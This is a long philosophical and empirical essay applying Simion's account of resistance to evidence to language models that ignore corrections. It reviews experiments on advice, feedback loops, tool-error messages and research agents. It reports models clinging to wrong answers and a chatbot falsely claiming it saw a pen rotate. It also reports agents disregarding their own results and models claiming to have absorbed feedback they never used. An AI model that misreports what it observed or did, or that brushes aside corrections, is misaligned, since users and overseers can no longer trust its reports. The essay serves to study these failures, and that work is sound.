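Williamson's defenders can still say that George knows what Anna told him, as they would in Case A. Simion therefore changes the case so that George stops listening whenever a woman speaks, and doesn't register that Anna said anything. Now he has no knowledge or experience of her testimony. On an account that requires him to have taken it in, he has no evidence from her, and so his more extreme sexism has improved his epistemic position.

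The same thing can happen with models. Suppose two models receive the same short page. One represents the sentence about blank rows but largely discounts it. The other has learned to disregard documentation whenever its weights supply an answer, so the sentence doesn't affect its processing. If evidence requires uptake, only the first model ignored evidence. On Simion's account, both did, if models of their type can easily take up such a sentence.

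Internalist accounts that base evidence on how things seem also have trouble with seemings that have bad causes. Simion compares two people to whom vaccines seem unsafe, one because reliable neighbours said so and the other because of an irrational fear of needles. If seemings are evidence whatever their cause, both people have evidence against vaccines. Similarly, "drops blank rows" may seem right to the model only because training rewarded confident answers. An internalist who says that this seeming gives it some support faces the same objection.

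A defender of E=K could try to explain George's mistake by saying that he was in a position to know better, while still counting only what he knows as evidence. Simion considers two versions of this reply. On the first, people are in a position to know whatever follows from, or is made probable by, what they already know. Her counterexample is Bill, a stubborn supporter of a bad president, whose false beliefs fit together so well that nothing he knows counts against the president.

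On the second, people are in a position to know a claim when they would know it if they believed it. If Bill's other beliefs stay the same, a new belief that the president is bad would clash with them too badly to be knowledge. If his other beliefs change too, the test becomes too easy to pass. For example, Ben grew up on a secluded island where everybody taught him to trust astrology, and he has never had access to any information against it. If he had left the island, he might have come to know that astrology is unreliable, but on the island he doesn't seem to be in a position to know it.

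Unlike Ben, Bill is surrounded by the information and won't take it in. Simion tries to capture this difference with her own definition, which is based on what someone of the same type could easily take up in the same surroundings.

### What a model could easily take up

Simion holds that a cogniser is in a position to know a fact if it has a cognitive capacity whose function is to generate knowledge and which can easily take up that fact in cognisers of its type. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since people can also learn a fact through other facts that support it. She places three limits on what counts as easy.

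The first limit is on the kinds of information someone can process. A car in the driveway is evidence for an adult that its owner is home, but not for Simion's three-year-old son, who can see the car but can't make the connection. Suppose the documentation states that the function "returns one record for every line in the file". A small model might quote this accurately but be unable to connect it with blank rows. The sentence then wouldn't be evidence for that model that its answer is wrong, though it would be for a more capable model.

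Simion also limits how many facts count. Nobody can process everything in their visual field, so she includes only as many facts as a person can take up at one time, starting with the most easily available, which in vision are those in the centre and in good light. Her third limit comes from the surroundings. People are expected to read the newspaper on the table but not to look for a letter under the doormat, because they can't read everything and testimony is more likely to be in the newspaper. A page that the programmer introduces with "here is the documentation" is like the newspaper, while a correction inside a long log of unrelated warnings is more like the letter.

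A short page in the context passes all three tests for most current chat models. Text in a very long prompt may not, because a model may be able to receive far more text than it can use when it answers a particular question. Researchers could test whether the sentence in Case C was available by planting similar sentences at the same depth in many other documents and counting how often comparable models use them. The sentence was easy to take up if the models use them 95% of the time, but not if they use them 5% of the time. Simion sets no threshold, so a rate of 50% would leave the matter open.

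Facts stored in the weights need similar treatment, because on Simion's account a fact isn't available just because it is in the head. A mental state that its owner can't reach isn't evidence, and even justified implicit beliefs may be out of reach. If a model answers the question about blank rows correctly under almost every ordinary wording but fails under one, the fact was probably available when it failed. If the right answer emerges only after an elaborate series of hints, or only through a probe, the fact probably wasn't available.

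Simion also accepts that whatever a subject knows is part of its evidence. This is hard to reconcile with requiring evidence to be easily available, because a model might know a fact about the function that it can't easily retrieve. She would have to deny that the model knows this fact, or accept that some evidence isn't easily available.

### Taking up evidence and gathering more

Simion distinguishes being in a position to know something from being in a position to come to know it. A person is in a position to know a fact if their capacities need only take it up and process it. If the person would first have to open their eyes, turn around, walk into another room or call somebody, they are only in a position to come to know it.

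Dave, the detective who can't believe that his friend the butler is guilty, has a colleague called Greg. Greg glances around the crime scene, finds nothing, and concludes that there is nothing to find. Both investigate badly, but only Dave resists evidence that he has.

The model in Case D is like Greg. It would have to request the page before it could take up the correction, so the correction isn't yet part of its evidence. The test is whether anything has to happen besides uptake and processing, however easy that extra step is. Turning one's head is easy, and requesting a page takes a model less effort than finding a sentence in a thousand pages, but both are extra steps. For models, this test gives a fairly clear boundary between text in the context and tool results they haven't requested.

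Simion blurs this boundary when she discusses social roles. She argues that a doctor who has missed recent research against a treatment is no longer justified in believing that it works, whereas a patient who learned about the treatment from a doctor still is. A doctor's role includes keeping up with the field, and on her view the role helps determine what type of cogniser the doctor is, and therefore which facts are available to the doctor. A company might deploy a model specifically to answer questions from the latest documentation. By analogy with the doctor, not opening the page would count against that model's answer, but not against the answer of a general chat model that happened to have a browser.

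But the doctor has to open a journal to find the research, so by Simion's earlier distinction the doctor is only in a position to come to know it. Flores, in *Resistance to Evidence, by Mona Simion*, reads the account as covering failures to gather evidence, and considers this one of its main attractions. On this reading, distracted and lazy people can't excuse themselves by saying they never looked. Greg and the model in Case D might then have had the evidence after all.

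The narrower reading handles Case D better. A model whose job is to check the documentation is careless if it answers without opening the page, and it is just as careless if the page would have confirmed its answer. So ignoring a correction can't be what makes it careless. A duty to look explains the carelessness in both situations, without implying that the model had evidence from a page it never received.

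Flores also thinks that Simion neglects what happens after people take in evidence. Somebody who reads an unwelcome study may look for reasons to distrust its authors, or think of other explanations for its results. If some of those explanations are good, the study supports its conclusion less than it first appeared to. The model in Case A could similarly read the sentence about blank rows and then reason that the page may describe an old version. Simion's account implies that the model had evidence against its answer. But whether it handled that evidence badly depends on how good its reasoning was, and the definition of a knowledge indicator doesn't help us judge that.

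### Which capacities to hold fixed

What a model "can" take up depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold both the prompt and the weights fixed, then apart from randomness in how it picks words, the model couldn't have processed the prompt differently. On this reading, it couldn't have taken up anything it didn't take up, so no model could ever fail to take up available evidence.

If we hold the weights fixed and let the prompt vary, a sentence is available when the model uses it under most ordinary wordings of the question. This is more sensible, but it excuses a model with a thorough enough bias. If training has made the model favor memorized answers over any document, no ordinary wording will get it to use the documentation, which therefore never becomes part of its evidence. Simion rejects the equivalent excuse for people. George may be unable to believe women, but he still should, because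 people with his cognitive architecture can.

If we instead hold fixed only the network's design and let its training vary, we count too much as evidence. A network with random weights can have the same design as a finished chat model, but it can't read. It would be absurd to say that the network has the documentation as evidence because it could have learned to read.

In deciding what a person is in a position to know, Simion counts stable features such as cognitive architecture and inherent physical limits, and disregards the person's existing biases, wishes and beliefs, which she calls cognitive "furniture". She admits that sorting features this way raises a "mild generality problem". The problem looks more serious for language models, because training puts the ability to read English and the bias against documentation into the same weights. The relevant type would have to be something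 like chat models of similar design and general ability, and a bias would be a tendency that such models can have or lack without losing that ability.

As a rough test of whether the model was able to use the page about blank rows, researchers could briefly train a copy to rely on pasted pages about unrelated subjects, then give it that page. If a little training is enough, the original model could probably read the page but its bias got in the way. If the copy needs extensive training, the original probably lacked the ability. Because "a little" is vague, there will be models for which it is indeterminate whether they ignored evidence.

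### Whether the account gives a model too much evidence

Williamson objects that a subject could know some facts individually but not all together, which is a problem for any account that counts every fact a subject could know as evidence. Simion replies that her account doesn't do this, because it limits a subject's evidence to as many facts as the subject can take up at once.

Simion also tries to turn the example against E=K. A detective learns that John is a butler and a very nice man with an impeccable record. He also gets information that witnesses saw the only butler of that description stab the victim, but he can't believe it because he doesn't want it to be true. He concludes from the other facts that John is innocent. Simion says E=K implies that he is justified.

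But the detective could easily consider all three claims together, so his case lacks the feature that made Williamson's difficult. He also knows that somebody told him the third claim, and on E=K this knowledge should already make him doubt John's innocence. The example does illustrate her general complaint about people who refuse to believe what they are told, but her limit on quantity is the better answer to Williamson.

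That limit raises a difficulty, which Williamson pointed out to Simion in conversation. When many facts are equally available, as simple truths of arithmetic may be, availability doesn't determine which of them a person has as evidence. Simion replies that other norms determine which range of facts the person ought to attend to, and that the most available facts in that range are the evidence. In a long prompt, hundreds of plainly written sentences may be equally easy for a model to take up. The programmer's question is the obvious way to choose among them, since it makes the sentences about loading files relevant and those about drawing charts irrelevant.

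Flores interprets Simion as holding roughly that when people are focused on one inquiry, facts that have nothing to do with it don't count as available to them. Simion uses an example from the philosopher Jane Friedman, who imagines spending an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could learn a huge number of other things in that hour, and it would be strange to accuse her of ignoring them all.

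A drawback of relying on relevance is that often nobody can tell that a sentence is relevant without reading it. If the correction about blank rows appears in a chapter on charts, a model that concentrates on the chapter about loading files will miss it. On Simion's account, that sentence probably isn't evidence for the model, however decisive it is, so her account can excuse the model for missing it. This seems right if even a careful reader would have missed the sentence.

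### Whether models must be able to know things

On this account, a fact can be part of a model's evidence even if the model doesn't know or believe it, but the model must have a capacity whose function is to generate knowledge. If language models can't know anything, they are never in a position to know anything either, so a sceptic about their knowledge will reject the charge in Case A as firmly as they would on E=K.

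Simion (2025), in *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, explains how something gets a function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because they pumped blood in the past, this benefited the animals that had them, and the benefit helps explain why hearts still exist. An individual can also acquire a function by learning, without evolution over generations. A language model's capacity to read documentation might therefore have the function of producing knowledge, if training preserved that capacity because it had led to correct answers.

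It might also give the capacity some other function. Flores asks why human cognition should have the function of generating knowledge in general, rather than only when knowledge is useful or not too uncomfortable. Psychologists have argued that human minds protect people from despair, or adjust beliefs to social rewards, and these effects could explain equally well why minds work as they do. Flores thinks Simion can answer by claiming only that some of our capacities have the function of generating knowledge, while others interfere with them. For a chat model, the rival function is to produce answers that raters like. If some part of the model's processing persists because it gets things right, Flores's suggestion would apply to that part, even if the model as a whole is built to please raters.

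A further difficulty for models is that artefacts usually have functions that serve somebody else. A search engine may have the function of giving its users knowledge without being in a position to know anything itself. If a language model's reading capacity has only the function of informing programmers, it doesn't meet Simion's condition in the way a person's eyesight does. Her defenders need to show that the model itself gains knowledge, so they face the same arguments about belief and knowledge in models as defenders of E=K.

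Simion developed the account for people. According to the University of Glasgow's *Professor Mona Simion* page, she is now working on a short book called *Knowledge and Artificial Intelligence*.

### The verdicts side by side

The table shows whether, on each account, the model has evidence that the function keeps blank rows. It assumes that models can have beliefs and knowledge, and it uses the functional version of internalism, which doesn't require consciousness.

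| Case | Internalism | E=K | Knowledge indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true correction in the prompt | Yes, if the model can produce the sentence when asked | Yes, but only the fact that the source asserted it | Yes, and the correction itself too if the model could easily have known it from the page |
| B: false correction in the prompt | Yes, the same as in Case A | Yes, that the source asserted it, unless the model knows the right answer | Yes, that the source asserted it, unless the model is in a position to know the right answer |
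| C: true correction deep in a long prompt | Yes, if some reasonable question leads the model to it | Probably not | Yes, if models of its type easily take up such a sentence |
| D: true correction one tool call away | No | No | No, with a possible exception for a model whose role is to check |
| E: right answer readable by a probe | Perhaps, if the information guides what the model does | Yes, if the model knows the answer | Yes, if models of its type can easily retrieve the answer |

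In Case A, the model has evidence on every account, but the strength of that evidence varies. If the page could hardly have been wrong, and only the model's stubbornness keeps it from knowing H, Simion's account includes H in the model's evidence and so gives H a probability of 1. On E=K, the probability stays at 0.79 because the model rejects the page. The gap is wider for a model that skips a short page. It doesn't know what the source asserted, so E=K gives it no evidence from the page, while Simion's account gives it the same evidence as a model that read the page and rejected it. An internalist has to ask whether the skipped sentence can still be elicited.

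In Case B, internalists fault the model as they do in Case A. When the right answer was stored in the model's weights, E=K can excuse the model if it knew the answer, and Simion's account can excuse it if it could easily have known the answer. If a model repeats "drops blank rows" only out of habit, and could have retrieved good grounds for saying so but didn't, it might therefore have enough evidence for its answer on Simion's account but not on E=K. Even then, it wouldn't have based its answer on that evidence.

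The accounts disagree most about Case C. Simion holds that if someone can take up a fact only after changing focus, they are merely in a position to come to know it. So if the model finds the sentence only when a question directs it to the right chapter, the sentence is evidence on internalism but not on her account. If comparable models find the sentence without help, but this one has a bias so strong that no question leads it there, the sentence is evidence on her account but not on internalism. On E=K, it isn't evidence in either situation, because the model doesn't know what the sentence says.

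In Case D, the three accounts differ only if Simion's treatment of the doctor extends to models.

In Case E, internalists hesitate to count a belief as evidence, while E=K counts it if it is knowledge. On Simion's account, the model can have the evidence without already having the belief. If similar models readily answer "keeps blank rows" when the question is worded slightly differently, this model was in a position to know that answer. If only a probe can recover the answer, the fact is as unavailable to the model as a deeply buried memory is to a person.

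## How models respond to corrections in experiments

Many experiments on corrections record only whether a model changes its answer, so they can miss a large change in its confidence. They would be more informative if they compared how much the confidence changed with how much the correction should have changed it.

### A measure of responsiveness

This comparison is easiest in log-odds. If a claim has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of its odds. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the claim that the function keeps blank rows, the ratio calculated earlier is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the documentation should add ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

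A model's responsiveness is the share of this change that it actually makes:

responsiveness = (log-odds after − log-odds before) / ln(likelihood ratio).

Suppose the model starts at a probability of 0.3, which is −0.85 in log-odds. The documentation should raise its log-odds by 2.20 to 1.35, a probability of 0.79. If the model moves only to 0.4, or −0.41 in log-odds, it has moved by 0.44, so its responsiveness is about 20%. A model that follows Bayes' rule scores 100%, one that doesn't react scores 0, and one that overreacts scores more than 100%. The score is negative if the correction makes a model more confident in its old answer.

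This model has to move from 0.3 to 0.5 to change its answer, which is 39% of the required change. So if it repeats "drops blank rows", it could have any responsiveness below 39%, and if it switches to "keeps blank rows", it could have any responsiveness above that, including a large overreaction.

To measure responsiveness properly, researchers have to know how reliable the source is, or at least what the model has reason to think about its reliability. They also have to track the model's confidence in one fixed claim, and check how much that confidence changes when the model answers again or reads an irrelevant page. Most experiments meet only some of these conditions.

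### Three causes of disregard

A low score doesn't reveal why the model failed to respond. There are three possible causes, and each calls for a different test:

- The model doesn't represent the correction. As in Case C, swapping the correction for a neutral sentence makes no difference to the activity that leads to the answer.
- The model represents the correction but doesn't use it. The swap changes its internal activity, and the model can state the correction when somebody asks, but its confidence in the answer is the same with either sentence.
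- The model uses the correction, but something else outweighs it. The correction lowers its confidence in the old answer, while its memory, its own earlier words or some habit pushes harder the other way. If researchers remove the competing influence, or make the correction stronger, the answer should change.

A correction can also lose to good evidence, and then the model may be right to keep its answer.

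Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a demonstration by the YouTuber FatherPhi, who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok what happens when someone holds a pen horizontally with both hands and lets go of one end. All three predicted that the loose end would swing down. He then let go of one end on live video and easily held the pen level with his other hand. ChatGPT replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected," and stood by this claim when he disputed it. Gemini and Grok had similar trouble.

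The article rules out a problem with vision because the chatbots could name the pen's colour and brand. But a single frame shows the colour, while it takes several to see whether the pen moved. The chatbots may never have represented that it stayed level. FatherPhi could have checked by starting a new conversation and, without first asking for a prediction, playing both the original video and one in which the pen does swing down. If a chatbot told the two apart, it would be able to represent the outcome, and its prediction would be the likely reason for the earlier mistake. If it described both videos the same way, the outcome probably never affected its answer.

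### Advice from a source of known accuracy

One experiment comes close to measuring responsiveness. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then told Gemma what another model had answered and how often that model was right, and asked for a final answer. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could make it agree or disagree with Gemma and set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. In some conditions, Gemma received no advice.

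The researchers also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer. In half of the conditions the answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". Nobody can hide a person's first answer from them in this way, because people remember what they said. Throughout, the researchers tracked Gemma's confidence in its first choice, even if it later switched.

When the advice disagreed with Gemma's first answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Across all conditions, seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21. Its confidence should hardly have changed, because the answer came from Gemma's own weights and seeing it again gave Gemma almost no new information about the city.

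Yet Gemma also gave the advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues divided the actual change in confidence by the change an ideal Bayesian reasoner would make. They used plain probabilities, so their ratio isn't quite the responsiveness defined above. With the first answer hidden, the ratio was 2.58 for advice that disagreed and 1.10 for advice that agreed. With the answer visible, the ratio for disagreeing advice was still 2.0 after they subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. Suppose a model is 0.8 confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 0.63. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to 0.37, and the model would switch answers.

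When an adviser disagreed with it, Gemma almost always switched answers if its confidence was below a certain threshold, and abruptly stopped switching above it. With two options, this threshold should equal the adviser's accuracy. The odds that the first answer is right are c / (1 − c), where c is the model's confidence, and disagreement from an adviser with accuracy a divides those odds by a / (1 − a). The result is below 1, so that switching is better, exactly when c is less than a. The table compares this ideal threshold with the confidence at which Gemma switched half of the time when its first answer was hidden.

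| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal threshold | Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma was right to resist when its confidence was above its thresholds, but it should have started resisting at a much lower confidence. If switching half of the time means it ended up about equally confident in both options, then the 70% adviser moved it from 0.96 to 0.5. Its log-odds changed by 3.18, but Bayes' rule requires a change of only 0.85, so its responsiveness was about 375%. The adviser with 50% accuracy was no better than a coin flip, so it should not have moved Gemma at all.

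People who mention that somebody disagrees with an answer are usually hinting that the answer is wrong, and Gemma may have responded to that hint. Researchers could test this by telling the model that a random number generator produced the advice. If Gemma still switched its answer, the hint would be a less likely explanation, and the model would seem to give too much weight to disagreement of any kind.

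Gemma switched answers more often as the adviser's stated accuracy rose, whether or not it could see its original answer. This means that when it kept a visible answer, it had used the advice, but seeing its own answer influenced it more. Hiding the answer is the right test for whether seeing it is the cause, and the programmer in Case A can run this test by deleting "drops blank rows" from the conversation and asking again with the documentation still in place.

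GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck with answers they could see. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did about as well on the latitudes but didn't follow the advice. Asking it what the other model had answered would be a first step towards finding out whether it had failed to represent the advice or just didn't use it.

### The old answer as text to copy

The model might keep a visible answer simply by copying it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer in the conversation with the wrong one. The model changed this wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own right answer only 8.8% of the time, so it did reread the question. Copying could still have contributed, since the model kept an obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, though some of the advice may have encouraged this.

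Copying can have a much stronger effect in agents. When a tool call fails, the software around an agent usually adds the failed call and its error message to the context and lets the model continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured whether this makes the model less likely to repeat the call. The experiment used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one setting, the models used twelve simulated office tools, and Gumaan created the failed calls by introducing a typical mistake into a correct call, such as leaving out a required argument. In the other, three of the models repaired Python programs with a planted bug, and the error messages came from Python itself.

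Let C be the context before the attempt, a the failed call and o the error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o),

which is positive if recording the failure makes the model less likely to write the call again. It was negative for all six models. On the office tools it averaged −17.38, or about −1.03 for each token of the call. Since e^1.03 ≈ 2.8, each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as probable. Out of four candidate calls, the failed one went from a probability of 0.06 to 0.54. If the probability of making a call reflects how good the model takes it to be, then responsiveness here was below zero.

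The models differed a lot in how often this changed their behaviour. If they had always chosen the most probable token, the smallest model would have repeated the failed call word for word 43% of the time, and two of the others would never have done so.

To separate copying from reading, Gumaan added a context in which a neutral message n acknowledges the call without reporting whether it worked. The total effect then splits into two parts:

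−G = [log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)] + [log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, n)].

The first bracket measures the effect of the call's presence when the message contains no new information, which isolates copying. The second measures what changes when the message reports a failure, which isolates reading. For the largest model on the office tools, copying contributed 11.67 and reading 2.24, for a total of 13.91. Overall, copying accounted for 83% of the effect.

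Reading the error message should have made the second bracket negative, but on the office tools it was positive for every model. Gumaan suggests that the message repeats the names of the tool and the argument, which makes them even easier for the model to repeat. On the Python programs, reading the message did help slightly. For one model, the presence of the faulty program raised that program's log-probability by 71.02, and the error message lowered it by 0.67.

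Gumaan concludes that the models can read error messages but that copying outweighs the effect. The Python results support this, as an extreme case in which the model uses a correction but something else outweighs it, but the results on the office tools don't. In the office-tool tests, Gumaan also replaced the error message with one reporting that the call had succeeded. In five of the six models, the call was on average at least as probable after the failure message as after the success message. Models that ignored the meaning of the message would produce much the same result. Gumaan could test whether the models' internal activity distinguishes "failed" from "succeeded". If it does, the models represent what the message reports without using it.

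The remedies Gumaan tried also help identify the cause. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls didn't reduce repetition. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, as we would expect if the text of the call was the main problem. Deleting the whole attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the context that had produced the mistake. A programmer who starts a new conversation after a bad answer, without pasting in the documentation, can expect the same mistake.

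Within each family of models, the larger ones copied less. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. As Gumaan says, this estimate is too uncertain to predict how large models behave.

### Ten rounds of feedback

Larger models can also fail to benefit from feedback, even when it comes from a source that knows the answer. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model attempted a problem and, if it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake. The model then tried again, up to ten times. In the paper's example, a model subtracts 23 golf balls from 58 to get 35, then subtracts the next 2 from 58 instead of 35, and the feedback points this out. The researchers replaced the final answer with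 "[masked]" wherever it appeared in the feedback.

The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, on nine sets of problems. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds of feedback. For each set, they estimated the accuracy of a model that used all the feedback, allowing for some poor feedback. After ten rounds, even the best models were still 15–25% below this estimate on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on difficult science questions.

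Better feedback helped. On the AIME problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, nearly 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, a model can always reach the right answer by its fourth attempt if it never repeats a rejected one, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Jiang and colleagues found that models often went back to the same one or two options instead.

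The researchers had another model, o4-mini, sort the problems that Claude 3.7 with extended thinking never solved. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the problem set, to resistance to feedback, and most of the others to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample. But "resistance" here includes any failure to apply good feedback correctly, and a model can accept that a step is wrong without being able to work out the right one. When the researchers had models multiply numbers by the rules of base 16, none got above 20%, and lack of skill seems a likelier explanation than refusal to accept the feedback. The programmer's model in Case A doesn't have that excuse, because the documentation states the answer.

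Jiang and colleagues tested several other explanations. Models weren't more resistant on topics that people look up often, or on problems that take more steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making the models' choice of words more random in each round helped very little. Having them produce 25 answers and discard any they had already tried helped more. This resembles Gumaan's finding that removing the failed call works better than arguing against it. Copying may be part of the cause here too, since the prompt contained every earlier answer, but nobody has yet tested this by replacing those answers with neutral descriptions.

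The best predictor of resistance was confidence. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped those that agreed, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of group i. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is about 0.69. They measured improvement as the share of initial errors that a model went on to fix. This share was close to zero when entropy was lowest and rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 when it was high.

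The researchers defined these samples as answers to a prompt that already included the feedback. A model that repeats its rejected answer 50 times after being told it is wrong will therefore have low entropy because it is resisting. To show that confidence causes resistance, they would have to measure confidence before giving the feedback, as Kumaran and colleagues did with the latitudes.

In more than 95% of cases, the models also said that they understood the feedback, and in more than 96% they said that they would update their beliefs. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-assessment. But chat models tend to agree when asked such questions, so a "yes" is poor evidence that a model has represented the feedback. A better test would be to ask the model which step was wrong and what should replace it. If it can't answer, it hasn't taken in the feedback. If it can answer but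 repeats the mistake in its next attempt, it has represented the feedback, but either it hasn't used it or something has outweighed it. Giving the model feedback written for a different problem could help to distinguish these two explanations. If this lowers the probability of the old answer as much as the real feedback does, the model isn't using the content of the real feedback.

### Supporting, conflicting and irrelevant documents

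Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison with documents. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions from three collections, each with a different kind of text in the prompt, and recorded the models' stated confidence. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o on school science questions.

| Text in the prompt | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Original supporting text | 0.986 | 91.5% |
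| Text that contradicts the original | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Original text plus contradictions of half of it | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Text from another question | 0.861 | 70% |

Supporting text raised confidence and accuracy, as it should. Conflicting text lowered both, but irrelevant text lowered confidence just as much, so the drop in confidence after the conflicting text may not be a response to what it said. An experiment on Case A therefore needs a condition in which the programmer pastes in an equally long page about some other function. Only a larger change than this page causes would show that the model had responded to the correction.

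Responsiveness can't be calculated from these averages. A model that is 0.9 confident in "drops", reads the documentation, and is then 0.9 confident in "keeps" has reversed its answer, but its average confidence is the same. Confidence also changed less clearly than accuracy did. Across all of Kim and colleagues' tests, the only confidence measure that dropped significantly after conflicting text was GPT-4o's stated confidence.

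Researchers were surprised that the models treated a text containing contradictions almost as if it were the original. This is less surprising if the models counted sentences, because the text contained all of the original but contradicted only half of it. The models may also have used what they already knew to decide which sentences to believe. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking about invented facts, which they couldn't already know, and giving the models equal numbers of sentences for and against each one.

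Kim and colleagues also varied the quality of the supporting evidence. They compared a reputable source with an anonymous post, recent findings with older ones, detailed text with vague text, and a controlled experiment with a witness's report. In every comparison, the models stated higher confidence when given the stronger evidence, although their accuracy didn't always improve. Nobody can say whether their confidence rose by the right amount without a figure for how much more reliable each source was.

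### Agents that ignore their own results

In all of these experiments, somebody else supplies the correction. Research agents can also produce evidence against their own ideas, for instance by running a chemical test and getting a result they hadn't predicted. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B. The agents worked in eight areas, on tasks such as identifying the ions in an unknown solution. A model labelled each step of the agents' written records with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief, and the researchers looked for patterns in how the steps connected.

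In 68% of the records, an agent obtained a result and carried on without incorporating it. In 53% it made a claim that it never tested, and in 71% it never updated a belief. In 26% the agent revised a belief because evidence had refuted it. Science News reports that the analysis covered 619 tasks, and describes the 26% as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence. That description makes the agents sound worse than the figure justifies, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right would have had nothing to revise.

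The 68% figure also has limitations. The rate was highest (82%) on tasks with a known procedure, where many results only confirm that a step has worked, and lowest (60%) on tasks that involve testing hypotheses. A written record may also omit information that the agent used. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the records, was also one of the three models tested. Still, these limitations probably don't fully explain a rate of 60% on tasks that depend on evidence.

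Some updates may be missing because nobody asked the agent to record them. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) compared an agent that only planned its work with one that followed a protocol for recording hypotheses, evidence and beliefs. The planning-only agent went from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to more hypotheses, without ever explicitly revising a belief. Under the protocol, beliefs flipped in both directions on every task. Some of the apparent disregard for evidence may therefore be a failure to write updates down, although the protocol could also have made the agent more responsive by prompting it to consider its beliefs.

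Changing the evidence is a better test of whether a model uses it than reading the record of its work. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents biological data in three versions: intact, with the evidence for the expected answer removed, and with that evidence reversed. As a control, it also shuffled the data and renamed the labels without altering what the data supported. Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, both in this control and when they repeated the task unchanged, so chance or formatting couldn't explain larger changes in their answers.

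The agents noticed when the evidence was missing, but they still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They may have learned the answers in training, in which case keeping them was not unreasonable. It is harder to defend their answers when the data was reversed, because those answers often stayed the same even though the data now supported a different option. The agents may have failed to use the reversed data, or their memory may have outweighed it. A failure to represent the data is a less obvious explanation, since they noticed when evidence was missing. Repeating the test with invented genes, about which they could remember nothing, would help show whether memory was responsible.

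An agent may also fail to use a result because it doesn't know what the result implies. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents often restored a malfunctioning system without identifying the cause, although they had usually obtained the evidence they needed. They reliably revised their hypotheses when they saw a piece of evidence in isolation. They could also find the decisive observation in a full record of experiments, but only if somebody told them what results to expect from each possible cause, because they couldn't work this out themselves.

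This matters for how programmers phrase a correction. As in the earlier example, a model may fail to connect "returns one record for every line in the file" with blank rows. The programmer can test for this by adding that dropping blank rows would leave fewer records than lines. If the model then changes its answer, it had represented the original sentence all along but had lacked the step from it to the conclusion that the function keeps blank rows.

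Gumaan attributes repeated mistakes to the software around the model, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues found that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained differences in success, and the choice between two kinds of agent software for only 1.5%. These findings needn't conflict, because neither kind of software was designed to keep failed calls out of the context, which was Gumaan's most effective change. Success at a whole scientific task also depends on much more than not repeating a failed call.

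The newest model that Ríos-García and colleagues tested dates from September 2025, and the experiments on advice, feedback and documents used older or much smaller ones. Nobody seems to have measured how far the flagship models of late 2026 move their confidence after a correction, compared with what Bayes' rule requires. Those models may show the failures described here less often, but the Claude agents' response to reversed data is a reason not to assume the failures have disappeared.

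### Giving way too easily

Some experiments find no resistance to correction. Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports on University of Arizona work with seven older models. Four of them, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance.

This result is less reassuring than it seems, because a model that changes its answer whenever somebody questions it would correct every error on a question with two options, but would also give up every right answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected all its errors and was also the most persuadable of the seven models, though the researchers attributed its persuadability mostly to sarcastic replies that they couldn't interpret reliably. Jiang and colleagues couldn't see whether a model would have abandoned a right answer, because they stopped as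 soon as it was right. To find out whether a model responds to the content of a correction, researchers have to challenge its right and wrong answers in the same way and compare how often it switches.

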